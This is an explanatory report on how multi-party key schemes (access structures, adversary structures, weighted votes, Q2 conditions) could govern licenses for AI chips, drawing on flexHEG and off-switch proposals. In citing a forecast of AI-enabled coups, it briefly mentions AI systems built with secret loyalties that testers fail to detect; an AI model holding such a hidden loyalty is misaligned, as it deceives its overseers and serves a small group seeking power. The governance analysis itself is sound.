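# Access structures, adversary structures and asymmetric quorum systems for AI compute keyholders

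## How AI compute could require several keyholders

An access structure is a list of the groups that may use some power together when no member may use it alone. A bank uses one when it requires two officers to turn keys to open a vault, and cryptographers use one when they split a secret so that only certain combinations of people can rebuild it. An adversary structure lists the groups that might be working together against everyone else. Quorum systems come from distributed computing, the study of how separate machines reach a common decision when some fail or send false messages. In an asymmetric quorum system, each participant makes its own assumptions about which others might send false messages.

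These tools can describe exactly who could permit the use of AI compute and who could abuse or block it. Compute here means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. At present the company that owns or rents the chips largely decides what they run. Several researchers have proposed chips that would run large jobs only with permission from outside the company. If only one party could give that permission, it would hold a great deal of power, which is the reason for considering several. In this section, a holder is a person or institution with a key whose use can count toward authorizing compute, and a coalition is any set of holders acting together.

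### What a lock could act on

The simplest target is a single chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a second, openly auditable processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the second processor, which can stop the chip from working. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and, optionally, blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

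A lock could instead act on a cluster, the large group of linked chips that a frontier training run needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes "multiparty control", under which the chips for such a run start working only after all parties cryptographically approve the workload. Small jobs could run without approval.

Several keyholders could also control the rules loaded on the chips. A flexHEG's second processor can enforce a ruleset, and Petrie and colleagues would let different actors write it, from the chip's owner up to a quorum of states. Chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. In a companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) specify that a chip should accept new rules only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorized them.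 They add that an update could change the conditions for accepting later updates. Control over the rules is therefore broader than control over one training run, because a coalition that can rewrite the rules may be able to remove the other keyholders.

The governed chips stop working without a license, which is a signed permission that expires. Only someone with the secret key can produce the signature, but a chip can check it without knowing the key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of redundant security blocks across each chip to enforce the license requirement. Because licenses expire, withholding the next one is enough to stop the chips, so a keyholder can have as much effect by refusing as by approving.

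### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented system makes an AI chip wait for permission from several outside keyholders. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveyed twenty hardware mechanisms in April and rated their feasibility on a four-step scale. Ansari gave multiparty control of training runs the lowest rating, "speculative", and noted, "No prototype exists". According to Ansari, nobody has worked out how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, who chooses the signatories, or how much delay the approvals would add. Ansari rated hardware off-switches one step higher, among the mechanisms that still need research and development. Petrie's off-switch design leaves approval by several independent entities to future work.

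Some components are further along than the complete system. An undated forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, reports a successful demonstration of an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024, but adds that the devices are not ready for deployment and that no flexHEG project is active. Engineers have also demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip returns proof of its identity, and the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

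Location checking has since become a condition of some sales. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require certain AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects read-only data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, so the tool monitors chips but does not license them.

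American legislation is moving slowly from tracking chips toward licensing them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are, but it would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The same article reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, plans a bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify an operating license before connecting. This would lock chips as well as track them, but nothing reported about the plan calls for more than one signature on the license.

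Proposals to stop AI models, rather than chips, also give the power to one party. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). James (2026) reports in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* that the bill covers models that cost $100 million or more to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, complained that the Commerce Department had to resort to an export law to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models temporarily, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

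Perhaps the closest thing to a compute key in use today is the key a manufacturer uses to sign firmware, the low-level code inside a device. Petrie and Aarne note that a device with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. They think it may be possible to modify the firmware of existing chips so that the chips need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. This approach would be quick to introduce but weak, because an attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat the signature check with a well-timed voltage glitch. Purpose-built hardware would resist attacks better but take longer to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated flexHEG chips would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them.

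How to allocate the keys is still an open design question, and the first licensing laws could settle it by default in favour of a single agency.

### Four possible holders

The strongest reason to avoid a sole keyholder comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always needed many people, because soldiers have to obey and officials have to administer. Leaders could end that dependence by replacing staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could also build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to detect, or a few insiders could keep the best systems for weapons design, strategy and hacking to themselves. Forethought sees the biggest risks in the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and its proposed remedies include sharing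 AI capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders. This is a forecast, and it assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power. Compute matters here because anyone who wants to run millions of copies of such a system needs the chips to do it.

A lock on those chips would create another power that someone could seize. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global regime over compute would have "significant potential for abuse", and their main answer is to require several major states to approve its rules. The running example below has a smaller and more mixed set of keyholders, each labelled with a letter.

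L is the lab that develops the AI. It knows what a training run is for and is best placed to notice when one goes wrong. A key would also let it resist a government that tried to commandeer its chips. But Forethought lists lab leaders among the likely coup-makers, and even a lab without such ambitions has reason to approve its own runs if it is racing competitors.

S is the state executive, meaning the head of government and the agencies under that person. It is responsible for national security and can enforce a refusal with police and courts. It could also license compute to its friends and deny it to its critics. Heads of state are on the same list.

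A is an ally, a friendly foreign government. Its officials do not work for S, so S cannot dismiss them. Forethought argues that a successful coup in the leading AI country could end with the coup's leaders controlling much of the rest of the world, so A has its own stake in preventing one. The drawback is that A serves its own country's interests, and might withhold a signature to win a trade concession or to let its own industry catch up.

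C is a court. Judges can ask whether a use of compute is lawful, and in a healthy system they do not take orders from the executive. Their independence has limits, though. In one of Forethought's illustrative scenarios, a judiciary under pressure from the head of state permits the executive branch to replace its staff with loyal AI systems. Courts are also slow, which matters when licenses expire.

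A legislature, a rival lab or an international agency could also reasonably hold a key. With four holders there are only fifteen possible coalitions, so a reader can check each one by hand. The case is an illustration. No published work appears to apply adversary structures to AI keyholders, so the results for L, S, A and C are new derivations from published theorems. The researchers who proved those theorems have not reviewed these derivations.

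### Why counting keys is not enough

The familiar way to share a power is a threshold rule. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n holders can authorize an action. Ansari likens multiparty control of training runs to the "two-person rule" for launching nuclear weapons, which is a threshold rule with very few people. With four holders there are four possible thresholds, and each sets both how many holders it takes to authorize an action and how many it takes to block one.

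| Rule | Holders needed to authorize | Holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 1 | 4 |
| Any two of four | 2 | 3 |
| Any three of four | 3 | 2 |
| All four | 4 | 1 |

The lab and the state might collude, since they are in the same country, the lab wants contracts and protection, and the state wants what the lab builds. If they do, an "any two of four" rule lets them authorize whatever they like without telling the ally or the court. An "any three of four" rule prevents this, but it also lets any two holders block a license. The lab and the state could then refuse every license until the ally and the court accept their terms.

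No other threshold works, because it would have to be at least three to stop L and S from authorizing as a pair and at most two to let A and C act without them.

Adding a fifth holder solves the problem only if that holder is independent. Under "any three of five", no two holders can authorize, and if any two refuse, the other three can still go ahead. But if the fifth holder is an agency whose director the head of state appoints, L, S and the agency may form a coalition of three, and the rule is then no safer than "any two of four". A threshold only counts holders, so it treats every pair alike, even though L with S is a much more dangerous pair than A with C.

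### Two questions about the same four holders

A rule that names its holders can treat those pairs differently, but its designers then have to answer two questions that a threshold lets them skip: which coalitions may authorize, and which coalitions might be corrupt together. The first answer is called an access structure, and the designers can choose it and build it into the signing system. The second is called an adversary structure, which the designers have to estimate and may get wrong.

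A holder is "corrupt", in the technical sense used here, if its key is used against the purpose of the arrangement for any reason. Its leaders may be ambitious, someone may have blackmailed them, or a thief may have copied the key. Even an honest court counts as corrupt while a hacker controls its signature.

Comparing the two lists gives two tests. An arrangement has safety if no coalition on the corrupt list can authorize by itself. "Any three of four" passes this test when L and S are the suspected pair, because they hold only two keys. Safety in this sense concerns only the keys, so a harmful AI model can still receive a license if honest holders misjudge it.

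Availability means that the remaining holders can still authorize when a corrupt coalition refuses to sign. Under the "any three of four" rule, suppose that only the court is corrupt and it rejects every request. The lab, the state and the ally hold the other three keys, so they can still issue licenses. But the lock also exists to let an honest holder refuse a training run that looks dangerous. The signing system can't distinguish that refusal from a corrupt one, because it receives no signature in either case, so the other three holders can also override the court when it is right to refuse.

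## Access structures and the coalitions that may authorize

An access structure has to meet one condition, called monotonicity: if a coalition may authorize, so may every larger coalition that contains it. If the ally and the court may license a training run, for instance, then the ally, the court and the lab may too. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, thought it "hard to imagine a meaningful method of sharing a secret" that broke this condition, and much the same is true of signatures. Suppose a designer wanted the court to sign with the lab or with the state, but never with both. No chip could enforce that, because the lab and the state could agree in private and then submit only one of their signatures with the court's.

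*Fourier-based Function Secret Sharing with General Access Structure* (Koshiba, 2017) divides coalitions into qualified groups, which may reconstruct a secret, and forbidden groups, which must learn nothing about it. Some coalitions may be neither qualified nor forbidden. Licenses have no such third category, because a coalition's signatures either make a license valid or do not.

The first secret-sharing methods, which Blakley and Shamir published separately in 1979, used thresholds. In 1987 Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed how to share a secret under any monotone list of coalitions, and they later published this work in a journal as *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing*. *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, a later paper, credits them with the first study of general access structures.

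### Three ways to write a rule

Four holders can form sixteen coalitions, counting the empty one, and a designer could mark each as authorized or unauthorized. A shorter way to record the same information is to list only the smallest authorized coalitions, meaning those that would lose their authority if any member left. The designer could also list only the largest unauthorized coalitions, meaning those that would gain authority if anyone else joined, or write a formula with "and" and "or" in which each letter means that a particular holder signs.

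Three possible rules for the lab (L), the state (S), the ally (A) and the court (C) differ in which coalitions may authorize. The wide rule lets any two holders authorize together, except L and S. The narrow rule lets A and C authorize together. It also lets L and S authorize if either A or C joins them. The two-sided rule requires one signature from L or S and one from A or C.

| Rule | Smallest authorized coalitions | Largest unauthorized coalitions | Formula |
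|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | {L,A}, {L,C}, {S,A}, {S,C}, {A,C} | {L,S}, {A}, {C} | (A and C) or ((L or S) and (A or C)) |
| Narrow | {A,C}, {L,S,A}, {L,S,C} | {L,S}, {L,A}, {L,C}, {S,A}, {S,C} | (A and C) or (L and S and (A or C)) |
| Two-sided | {L,A}, {L,C}, {S,A}, {S,C} | {L,S}, {A,C} | (L or S) and (A or C) |

A coalition is authorized if it contains one of the smallest authorized coalitions. The lab, the state and the court are authorized under the narrow rule because {L,S,C} is itself one of those smallest coalitions, and under the wide rule because they contain {L,C}. A coalition is unauthorized if it fits inside one of the largest unauthorized coalitions.

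Either list yields a formula. The formula from the smallest authorized coalitions joins the members of each coalition with "and", then joins the coalitions with "or". The formula from the largest unauthorized coalitions requires at least one person outside each coalition to sign. Under the two-sided rule, {L,S} is unauthorized, so A or C must sign, and {A,C} is unauthorized, so L or S must sign. Joining these two requirements with "and" gives the formula in the table. Many formulas can express the same rule, and Benaloh and Leichter prefer short ones because the length determines how many pieces of a secret key each holder has to keep.

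All three rules stop the lab and the state from authorizing as a pair, which "any two of four" would have allowed. The wide and narrow rules let the ally and the court authorize as a pair, but the two-sided rule requires the lab or the state to join them. A designer might prefer the two-sided rule if worried that an outside power and a slow judiciary could license compute without the consent of the people who have to run it.

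### Which coalitions can block

A blocking set is a coalition whose refusal leaves the others unable to authorize. If the state and the court refuse, the lab and the ally remain. Those two can authorize under the wide rule but not under the narrow rule, so the state and the court form a blocking set only under the narrow rule, where they can stop every license.

The smallest blocking sets are therefore the complements of the largest unauthorized coalitions, where the complement of a coalition is everyone outside it. The full list of blocking sets is called the dual of the access structure. *Quantum secret sharing for general access structures* (Smith, 1998) formally defines the dual as the set of complements of the coalitions that cannot recover a secret. Changing every "and" to "or" and every "or" to "and" in the access structure's formula gives the formula for its dual. For the two-sided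 rule this gives (L and S) or (A and C), so either pair can block by refusing together.

| Rule | Smallest blocking sets | Coalitions that can authorize | Coalitions that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | {A,C}, {L,S,A}, {L,S,C} | 10 | 6 |
| Narrow | {L,A}, {L,C}, {S,A}, {S,C}, {A,C} | 6 | 10 |
| Two-sided | {L,S}, {A,C} | 9 | 7 |

The wide and narrow rules are duals of each other, meaning that the coalitions that can authorize under one are exactly those that can block under the other.

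In each row the last two numbers add up to sixteen. A coalition can block only if its complement cannot authorize, so adding a coalition to the authorized list removes its complement from the blocking list. This makes licenses easier to obtain but harder to refuse. For example, if the lab and the ally can authorize together, the state and the court can no longer block as a pair.

The choice between the wide and narrow rules is largely a choice about this exchange. Under the wide rule, a lab that wants a license can go to the ally if the court refuses, or to the court if the ally refuses. Under the narrow rule, it also needs the state's signature, unless the ally and the court both sign. The drawback of the narrow rule is that a dispute can stop the chips. If the lab and the ally both withdraw, the state and the court can keep issuing licenses under the wide rule but not under the narrow one.

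Smith calls an access structure self-dual when the coalitions that can authorize are exactly those that can block. A rule that lets any two of three holders authorize is self-dual, because any two can also block. Four holders can have a self-dual rule too, provided one of them counts for more. For example, if the court can authorize with any one other holder, and the other three can authorize together without it, then eight coalitions can authorize and the same eight can block.

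None of the three rules in the tables gives anyone a veto, which is the power to block alone. A holder with a veto belongs to every smallest authorized coalition, so the holder's letter appears outside the brackets in the formula, joined to the rest by "and". Adding a veto for the court to the narrow rule gives C and (A or (L and S)). Authorization then requires the court together with either the ally or both the lab and the state.

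Giving one keyholder a veto can remove another's influence. Adding a veto for the court to the two-sided rule gives C and (L or S) and (A or C). Since the court's signature is now required and also satisfies (A or C), the rule reduces to C and (L or S). The ally still holds a key, but its signature can never affect the outcome, which a negotiator for the ally would miss by looking only at the list of keyholders.

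### Rules with weighted votes

Many institutions give members different numbers of votes and set a quota. The narrow rule fits this pattern if the ally and the court have two votes each, the lab and the state have one each, and the quota is four. The ally and the court reach the quota together. The lab and the state have two votes between them, so they also need the ally or the court. Every other pair has three votes and fails.

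The same votes with a quota of three produce the wide rule. If the holders have W votes in total, in whole numbers, and the quota is q, a coalition can block when it holds at least W − q + 1 votes, because the other holders then have at most q − 1. Under the narrow rule, that threshold is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. The dual of a weighted rule is therefore always a weighted rule with the same votes and a quota of W − q + 1.

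The United Nations Security Council's voting rule is equivalent to a weighted one, although it does not mention weights. The Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. A non-procedural decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it. Giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, with a quota of 39, produces the same result. The five permanent members have 35 votes and need four elected members to join them. Without one permanent member, all the others together have only 38. Blocking takes seven votes, so any one permanent member or any seven elected members can do it. In practice, a permanent member may abstain without vetoing. A license system that counts signatures would need an extra kind of message to distinguish abstention from refusal, since both leave the signature missing.

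No weights produce the two-sided rule. Suppose some did, with quota q. The lab and the ally can authorize, so their votes add up to at least q, and so do those of the state and the court:

w(L) + w(A) ≥ q and w(S) + w(C) ≥ q.

The lab and the state cannot authorize, and neither can the ally and the court:

w(L) + w(S) < q and w(A) + w(C) < q.

Adding the first two inequalities shows that the four holders together have at least 2q votes, but adding the other two shows that they have fewer than 2q, so no such weights exist.

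Benaloh and Leichter proved a closely related result in 1988. They showed that no weighted voting rule allows a secret to be recovered by either of two pairs of people but not by a mixture of the two. In each pair, the person with more votes must have at least half the quota, so those two people, one from each pair, can reach the quota together. If L and S are one pair and A and C are the other, the rule that either pair suffices is the dual of the two-sided rule. Since duals of weighted rules are weighted, their theorem also rules out weights for the two-sided rule.

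Four holders allow 168 monotone rules, including "always authorize" and "never authorize". Mathematicians call such totals Dedekind numbers, after Richard Dedekind, who gave this one in 1897. With a fifth holder the total rises to 7,581. Only four of the 168 rules are simple thresholds. Votes and quotas can express 150 of the 168, including those four, and a hand count finds 18 that they cannot. In each of the 18, the holders can be split into two pairs that can both authorize, or into two different pairs, neither of which can. Negotiators who bargain only over how many votes each party gets will never reach some of the possible rules, including the two-sided rule, which they might well want.

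Votes are also a poor guide to influence, which is better measured by counting swings. A holder has one swing for each coalition that cannot authorize alone but can once the holder joins. Under the narrow rule, the ally has four swings, with {C}, {L,S}, {L,C} and {S,C}. The court also has four, by symmetry. The lab has only two, with {S,A} and {S,C}, and so does the state, with {L,A} and {L,C}.

In this case the ratio of swings happens to match the ratio of votes, two to one. In the Security Council, a permanent member has a swing in 848 coalitions and an elected member in 84, a ratio of about ten to one, although their weights are seven to one.

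Swing counts also have a limitation that matters for compute. They measure how often a holder is decisive, but not which other holders it needs. Every holder has three swings under the two-sided rule, under "any two of four" and under "any three of four", so the three rules are equally fair and indistinguishable by swings alone. Yet of the three, only "any two of four" lets the lab and the state authorize as a pair.

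### Compartments and ranks

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, approached the problem from military command and arms control. At a conference in 1988, he argued that real organizations need more than threshold rules. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) describes two additional kinds of rule, which he calls compartmented and multilevel.

A compartmented rule divides the holders into groups and sets a threshold within each. One example is a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union under which some action requires the consent of both. Each country keeps a team of controllers at the site. Neither country trusts its own controllers unconditionally, so each requires at least two of them to agree before its consent counts. The action therefore requires the agreement of any two Americans and any two Soviets. If every American but only one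 Soviet agrees, the action remains blocked.

The "and" protects each country from the other, while the threshold of two protects each country from a single disloyal controller among its own. In the follow-up paper *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons stresses that no party to such a treaty can substitute for another, and that each may organize its own team as it likes. The same freedom would be useful for compute. Without changing the rest of a formula, the letter for the court could stand for any two of three judges, and the letter for the ally could stand for a minister and a regulator who must both sign.

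Treaties of this kind also show why weighted voting sometimes fails. It lets enough votes from one side replace a missing vote from the other, which the treaty is meant to prevent. With four controllers on each team, two Americans and two Soviets can act together, and so can the remaining four. If one Soviet from the first group changes places with an American from the second, the first group has three Americans and one Soviet, and the second has one American and three Soviets. Neither group can now act, although their combined votes have not changed, so no choice of weights can reproduce the treaty's rule. The two-sided rule is the smallest version of the treaty, with two teams of two and one signature required from each.

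The wide rule is also compartmented. The lab and the state share one compartment, and the ally and the court each have their own. One signature commits a compartment, and any two of the three compartments can authorize. If the lab and the state both sign, their agreement counts once, like that of two people from the same office.

A multilevel rule ranks the holders and requires more signatures when the signers are of lower rank. In Simmons's banking example, two vice presidents can open a vault, and so can three senior tellers. With a separate threshold scheme for each rank, one vice president and two tellers could not open the vault, which Simmons thought most banks would find unacceptable. A senior member should at least be able to stand in for a junior one. Unlike the treaty, this rule can be expressed as weighted votes, with three for each vice president, two for each teller and a quota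 of six.

The narrow rule puts the ally and the court in an upper rank and the lab and the state in a lower one. The two upper-rank holders can authorize together, and so can any three holders regardless of rank. Simmons wanted lower ranks to have some authority because an enemy might destroy a headquarters before it could send out its codes. For compute, the corresponding worry is that the court may be closed or the ally's government may have fallen. In either case, the lab and the state can still renew a license if the remaining upper-rank holder agrees.

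Simmons later treated both kinds as special cases of one general idea. His *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* uses "access structure" for the list of groups that can recover a secret or initiate a controlled action. Issuing a compute license is a controlled action in this sense.

### Approval rules proposed for flexHEGs

The most detailed discussion of approval rules for AI chips concerns flexHEGs, tamper-proof devices that enforce rules on the chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider who should sign changes to those rules. The keyholders, which they call approvers, are major states or groups of states. Aarne and Petrie compare the options in words, but each option can be written as an access structure, which then determines its blocking sets.

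| What the signatures do | Who must sign | Smallest coalitions that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rules by consensus | All approvers | Any one approver |
| Change the rules by supermajority | Holders of k votes out of n | Holders of n − k + 1 votes |
| Extend the current rules, lenient version | Any one approver | All approvers |
| Extend the current rules, stricter version | More than half of the approvers | At least half of the approvers |
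| License a particular chip | Any one of several major states | All of those states |

Aarne and Petrie start from consensus, mainly because it protects against abuse. If any approver can veto a change, nobody can use the rules to promote one group's political goals. Adding approvers strengthens this protection but slows agreement, and the least worried approver decides how strict the rules become. Smaller states would have little reason to join a system run by a few powerful ones, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could act as one approver. In a formula, the bloc would be a single letter that stands for its own voting rule.

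When every approver must sign to add a restriction, the least worried approver decides whether it takes effect. If every approver instead had to sign before a training run could start, the same rule would leave the decision to the most worried one. Whether requiring every signature makes a system cautious or permissive therefore depends on what happens when someone refuses.

The alternative is to require a supermajority of votes, and some states could hold more votes than others. Even a large multinational company might bargain for a vote. If a state had too few votes to block a decision, the others could vote to slow down a type of chip that mainly that state uses, or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes for an effective veto. They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule one state, since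 that could prevent a concentration of power, and states might accept the risk if none of them knew who would be overruled. They say a state needs n − k votes to block a decision alone, but it needs n − k + 1, because a state with n − k votes leaves the others with the k votes required to authorize.

Requiring consensus is dangerous when the rules expire, because a single approver could shut down every chip by refusing to sign the next version, and could demand concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could do even more damage, because its refusal would disable only everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie propose making it easier to extend the current rules than to change them. The same holders would then have two access structures, one for each action.

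One option is to let any one approver extend the current rules, but then, after all the approvers had agreed on stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its own data centers. Requiring a majority makes that harder. With three approvers, however, a majority is two, and "any two of three" is self-dual, meaning that any two approvers can block an extension as well as authorize one. Two approvers could still refuse together and make demands of the third.

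Another possibility is to accept the veto and apply it to everything. AI development could then continue only with the consent of all the major parties. Aarne and Petrie think some people would find this justified, given what is at stake for everyone else. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for research and development. Chips that serve existing AI systems, some of them critical, could fall back on a fixed set of basic rules when an update expired.

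For licenses on individual chips, they suggest the opposite arrangement, where a signature from any one of several major states is enough. No government could then switch off a rival's chips unless all the others on the list agreed to withhold their signatures too. But any one of those governments could also keep a dangerous project running.

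## Adversary structures and the coalitions assumed corrupt

How good an approval rule is depends on which holders might act together against the others. An adversary structure lists the coalitions that might do so. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer, cryptographers at ETH Zurich, introduced adversary structures in 1997 and developed them in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000). They were studying multi-party computation, in which a group calculates a result from its members' private data without anyone revealing the data. *Multi-party computation* (Hirt, 2001) gives the example of people who work out their average income without learning what anyone else earns.

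Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* (1999), describe an adversary structure as the set of all groups that could cheat together without harming the security of the computation. The designers of a license system would instead start by listing the coalitions they fear, then look for a rule that withstands all of them.

### Listing the corrupt coalitions

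The list of coalitions that might be corrupt has to meet one condition: if a coalition is on the list, so is every smaller coalition inside it. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* (Smith and Stiglic, 1998) states this formally. For example, if the lab and the state might be corrupt together, the lab might also be corrupt alone. By contrast, if a coalition has authority, so does every larger coalition that contains it.

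In the base case, the largest corrupt coalitions are {L,S}, {A} and {C}. The full list has six entries: {L,S}, the four single holders, and the empty coalition, which covers the case where everyone is honest. The designers assume that the corrupt holders form one of these six, but they don't know which. Fitzi and colleagues point out that participants typically don't know even after a computation has finished.

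Only the largest coalitions need to be listed, because a rule that passes both tests for a coalition also passes them for every smaller coalition within it. If L and S cannot authorize together, neither can authorize alone, so the rule is safe against each of them. If A and C can authorize when L and S both refuse, then S, A and C can authorize when only L refuses, because that group includes A and C. The base case therefore needs six checks, two for each of its three largest coalitions. Researchers in distributed computing keep only the largest sets and call the result a fail-prone system. Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, note that this is another name for an adversary structure.

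Threshold assumptions are adversary structures too. The base case falls between "any one holder might be corrupt" and "any two holders might be corrupt."

| Assumption | Largest corrupt coalitions | Entries on the full list | Two coalitions that include everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one holder | {L}, {S}, {A}, {C} | 5 | None |
| Base case | {L,S}, {A}, {C} | 6 | None |
| Any two holders | All six pairs | 11 | {L,S} and {A,C}, for example |

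The first assumption leaves out the most obvious threat, collusion between the lab and the state. The third includes it but also counts the ally and the court as likely conspirators, so no rule can be both safe and available. The base case adds only the lab and the state, the pair that worries the designers.

Hirt explains that, in general, such a list lets a system withstand some collusions larger than a threshold would allow, if it gives up protection against others. With four holders, designers could even withstand a conspiracy of L, S and A, but they would have to assume that the court is always honest. The only safe and available rule would then let the court decide alone.

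Lists of this kind suit small groups whose members differ, as Hirt and Tschudi note in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation* (2013). They also note that the list can grow exponentially with the number of participants, and they expect about a million entries for 25 participants. Their computations need more resources as the list grows. Four holders have only sixteen coalitions, so length is not a problem here.

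### When a safe and available rule exists

An adversary structure satisfies Q2 if no two of its coalitions together include every holder. Hirt and Maurer proved that, when corrupt holders only spy on the others, the group can compute every function if and only if the structure satisfies Q2. If corrupt holders can also send false messages, the structure must satisfy the stronger condition Q3, meaning that no three of its coalitions together include every holder. Q2 is still enough in that case if the holders can broadcast messages reliably and accept a tiny probability of error.

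A license system has a simpler task than computing arbitrary functions, but the same condition applies. A rule that is both safe and available exists exactly when the adversary structure satisfies Q2. The derivation for licenses is new and takes only a few lines.

Suppose first that Q2 fails, so that two coalitions on the corrupt list, B₁ and B₂, cover everyone.

1. B₁ might be corrupt and refuse to sign. Availability then requires the holders outside B₁ to be able to authorize.
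2. Each of those holders belongs to B₂, because B₁ and B₂ cover everyone.
3. Adding holders to an authorized coalition leaves it authorized, so B₂ can authorize.
4. B₂ is on the corrupt list, so safety forbids this.

Every rule therefore fails one of the two tests, even if B₁ and B₂ are never corrupt at the same time. The designers can't rule out either being corrupt, and the signing system receives the same signatures when B₁ is corrupt and refuses to sign as when B₂ is corrupt and acts alone.

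Now suppose that Q2 holds, and let every coalition that is not on the corrupt list authorize.

1. This is a proper access structure. If a coalition is off the list, every larger coalition is off it too, because the list contains all the parts of its members.
2. It is safe, because no coalition on the list can authorize.
3. It is available. Take any coalition on the list. Together with its complement it covers everyone, so by Q2 the complement is off the list and can authorize.

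Smith expresses the Q2 condition through duality. An adversary structure satisfies Q2 exactly when it is contained in its own dual, which means that whenever a coalition is in the structure, its complement is not.

This also limits how many coalitions can be on the corrupt list. Four holders form sixteen coalitions, which make eight pairs of a coalition and its complement. At most one coalition from each pair can be on the list, so it can have at most eight entries, and the base case has six.

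### The widest and narrowest rules

For the base case, the two tests sort the sixteen coalitions into three groups. Safety requires that the six coalitions on the corrupt list cannot authorize, and availability requires that their six complements can. Neither test constrains the remaining four.

| Status | Coalitions |
|---|---|
| Must not authorize | None of the holders, {L}, {S}, {A}, {C}, {L,S} |
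| Must be able to authorize | {A,C}, {L,S,A}, {L,S,C}, {L,A,C}, {S,A,C}, all four holders |
| Designers may choose | {L,A}, {L,C}, {S,A}, {S,C} |

If the designers authorize all four optional pairs, they get the wide rule. If they authorize none, they get the narrow rule. The wide rule is thus the most permissive rule that is still safe, and the narrow rule is the least permissive that is still available. Cachin and Tackmann describe the same construction for quorums, taking the complement of each largest corrupt set. Applied to {L,S}, {A} and {C}, it gives {A,C}, {L,S,C} and {L,S,A}, which are the smallest authorized coalitions of the narrow rule. (Quorums have to meet a further condition, Q3, which licenses alone do not need.)

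Every coalition of three is already authorized, so the designers can decide on each optional pair separately, which gives sixteen safe and available rules. One of them authorizes {S,A} and {S,C} but not {L,A} or {L,C}, and is equivalent to "any two of the state, the ally and the court". The lab's signature never matters under this rule, so the base case alone gives no reason for the lab to have a key. A designer who wants to give it one needs another argument, such as the lab's better knowledge of what a training run is for.

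The two-sided rule is safe in the base case, but it is not among the sixteen because it does not let the ally and the court authorize as a pair. The lab and the state could therefore stop every license.

The wide and narrow rules protect equally well if the assumptions are right, but differ if they are wrong. If the lab and the ally collude, which the base case rules out, they can license whatever they want under the wide rule. Under the narrow rule they cannot, but they can block everyone else. The same is true of each of the other three optional pairs. Designers who fear an improper training run more than an idle cluster should lean toward the narrow rule, and those who fear an idle cluster more should lean toward the wide one.

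Under all sixteen rules, the ally and the court can license compute without the lab or the state. They must be able to, because the lab and the state might refuse together for corrupt reasons. A government would probably object to a foreign power and a judge running its country's AI policy. Its lawyers might try to remove {A,C} from the authorized list while keeping everything else, but the proof shows that this is impossible. They would have to argue that the lab and the state would never corruptly refuse together, or accept that the chips stop if that happens.

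The base case also assumes that the ally and the court are never corrupt together. Since {L,S} is on the list, {A,C} cannot be. If someone blackmailed a judge on behalf of the ally's government, the ally and the court could together authorize under any of the sixteen rules.

### Adding threats one at a time

Most designers would go beyond the base case and add the coalition {S,C}, because the head of state may appoint judges or control the court's budget. The largest corrupt coalitions are then {L,S}, {S,C} and {A}. Q2 still holds because {L,S} and {S,C} together leave out A, {L,S} and {A} leave out C, and {S,C} and {A} leave out L.

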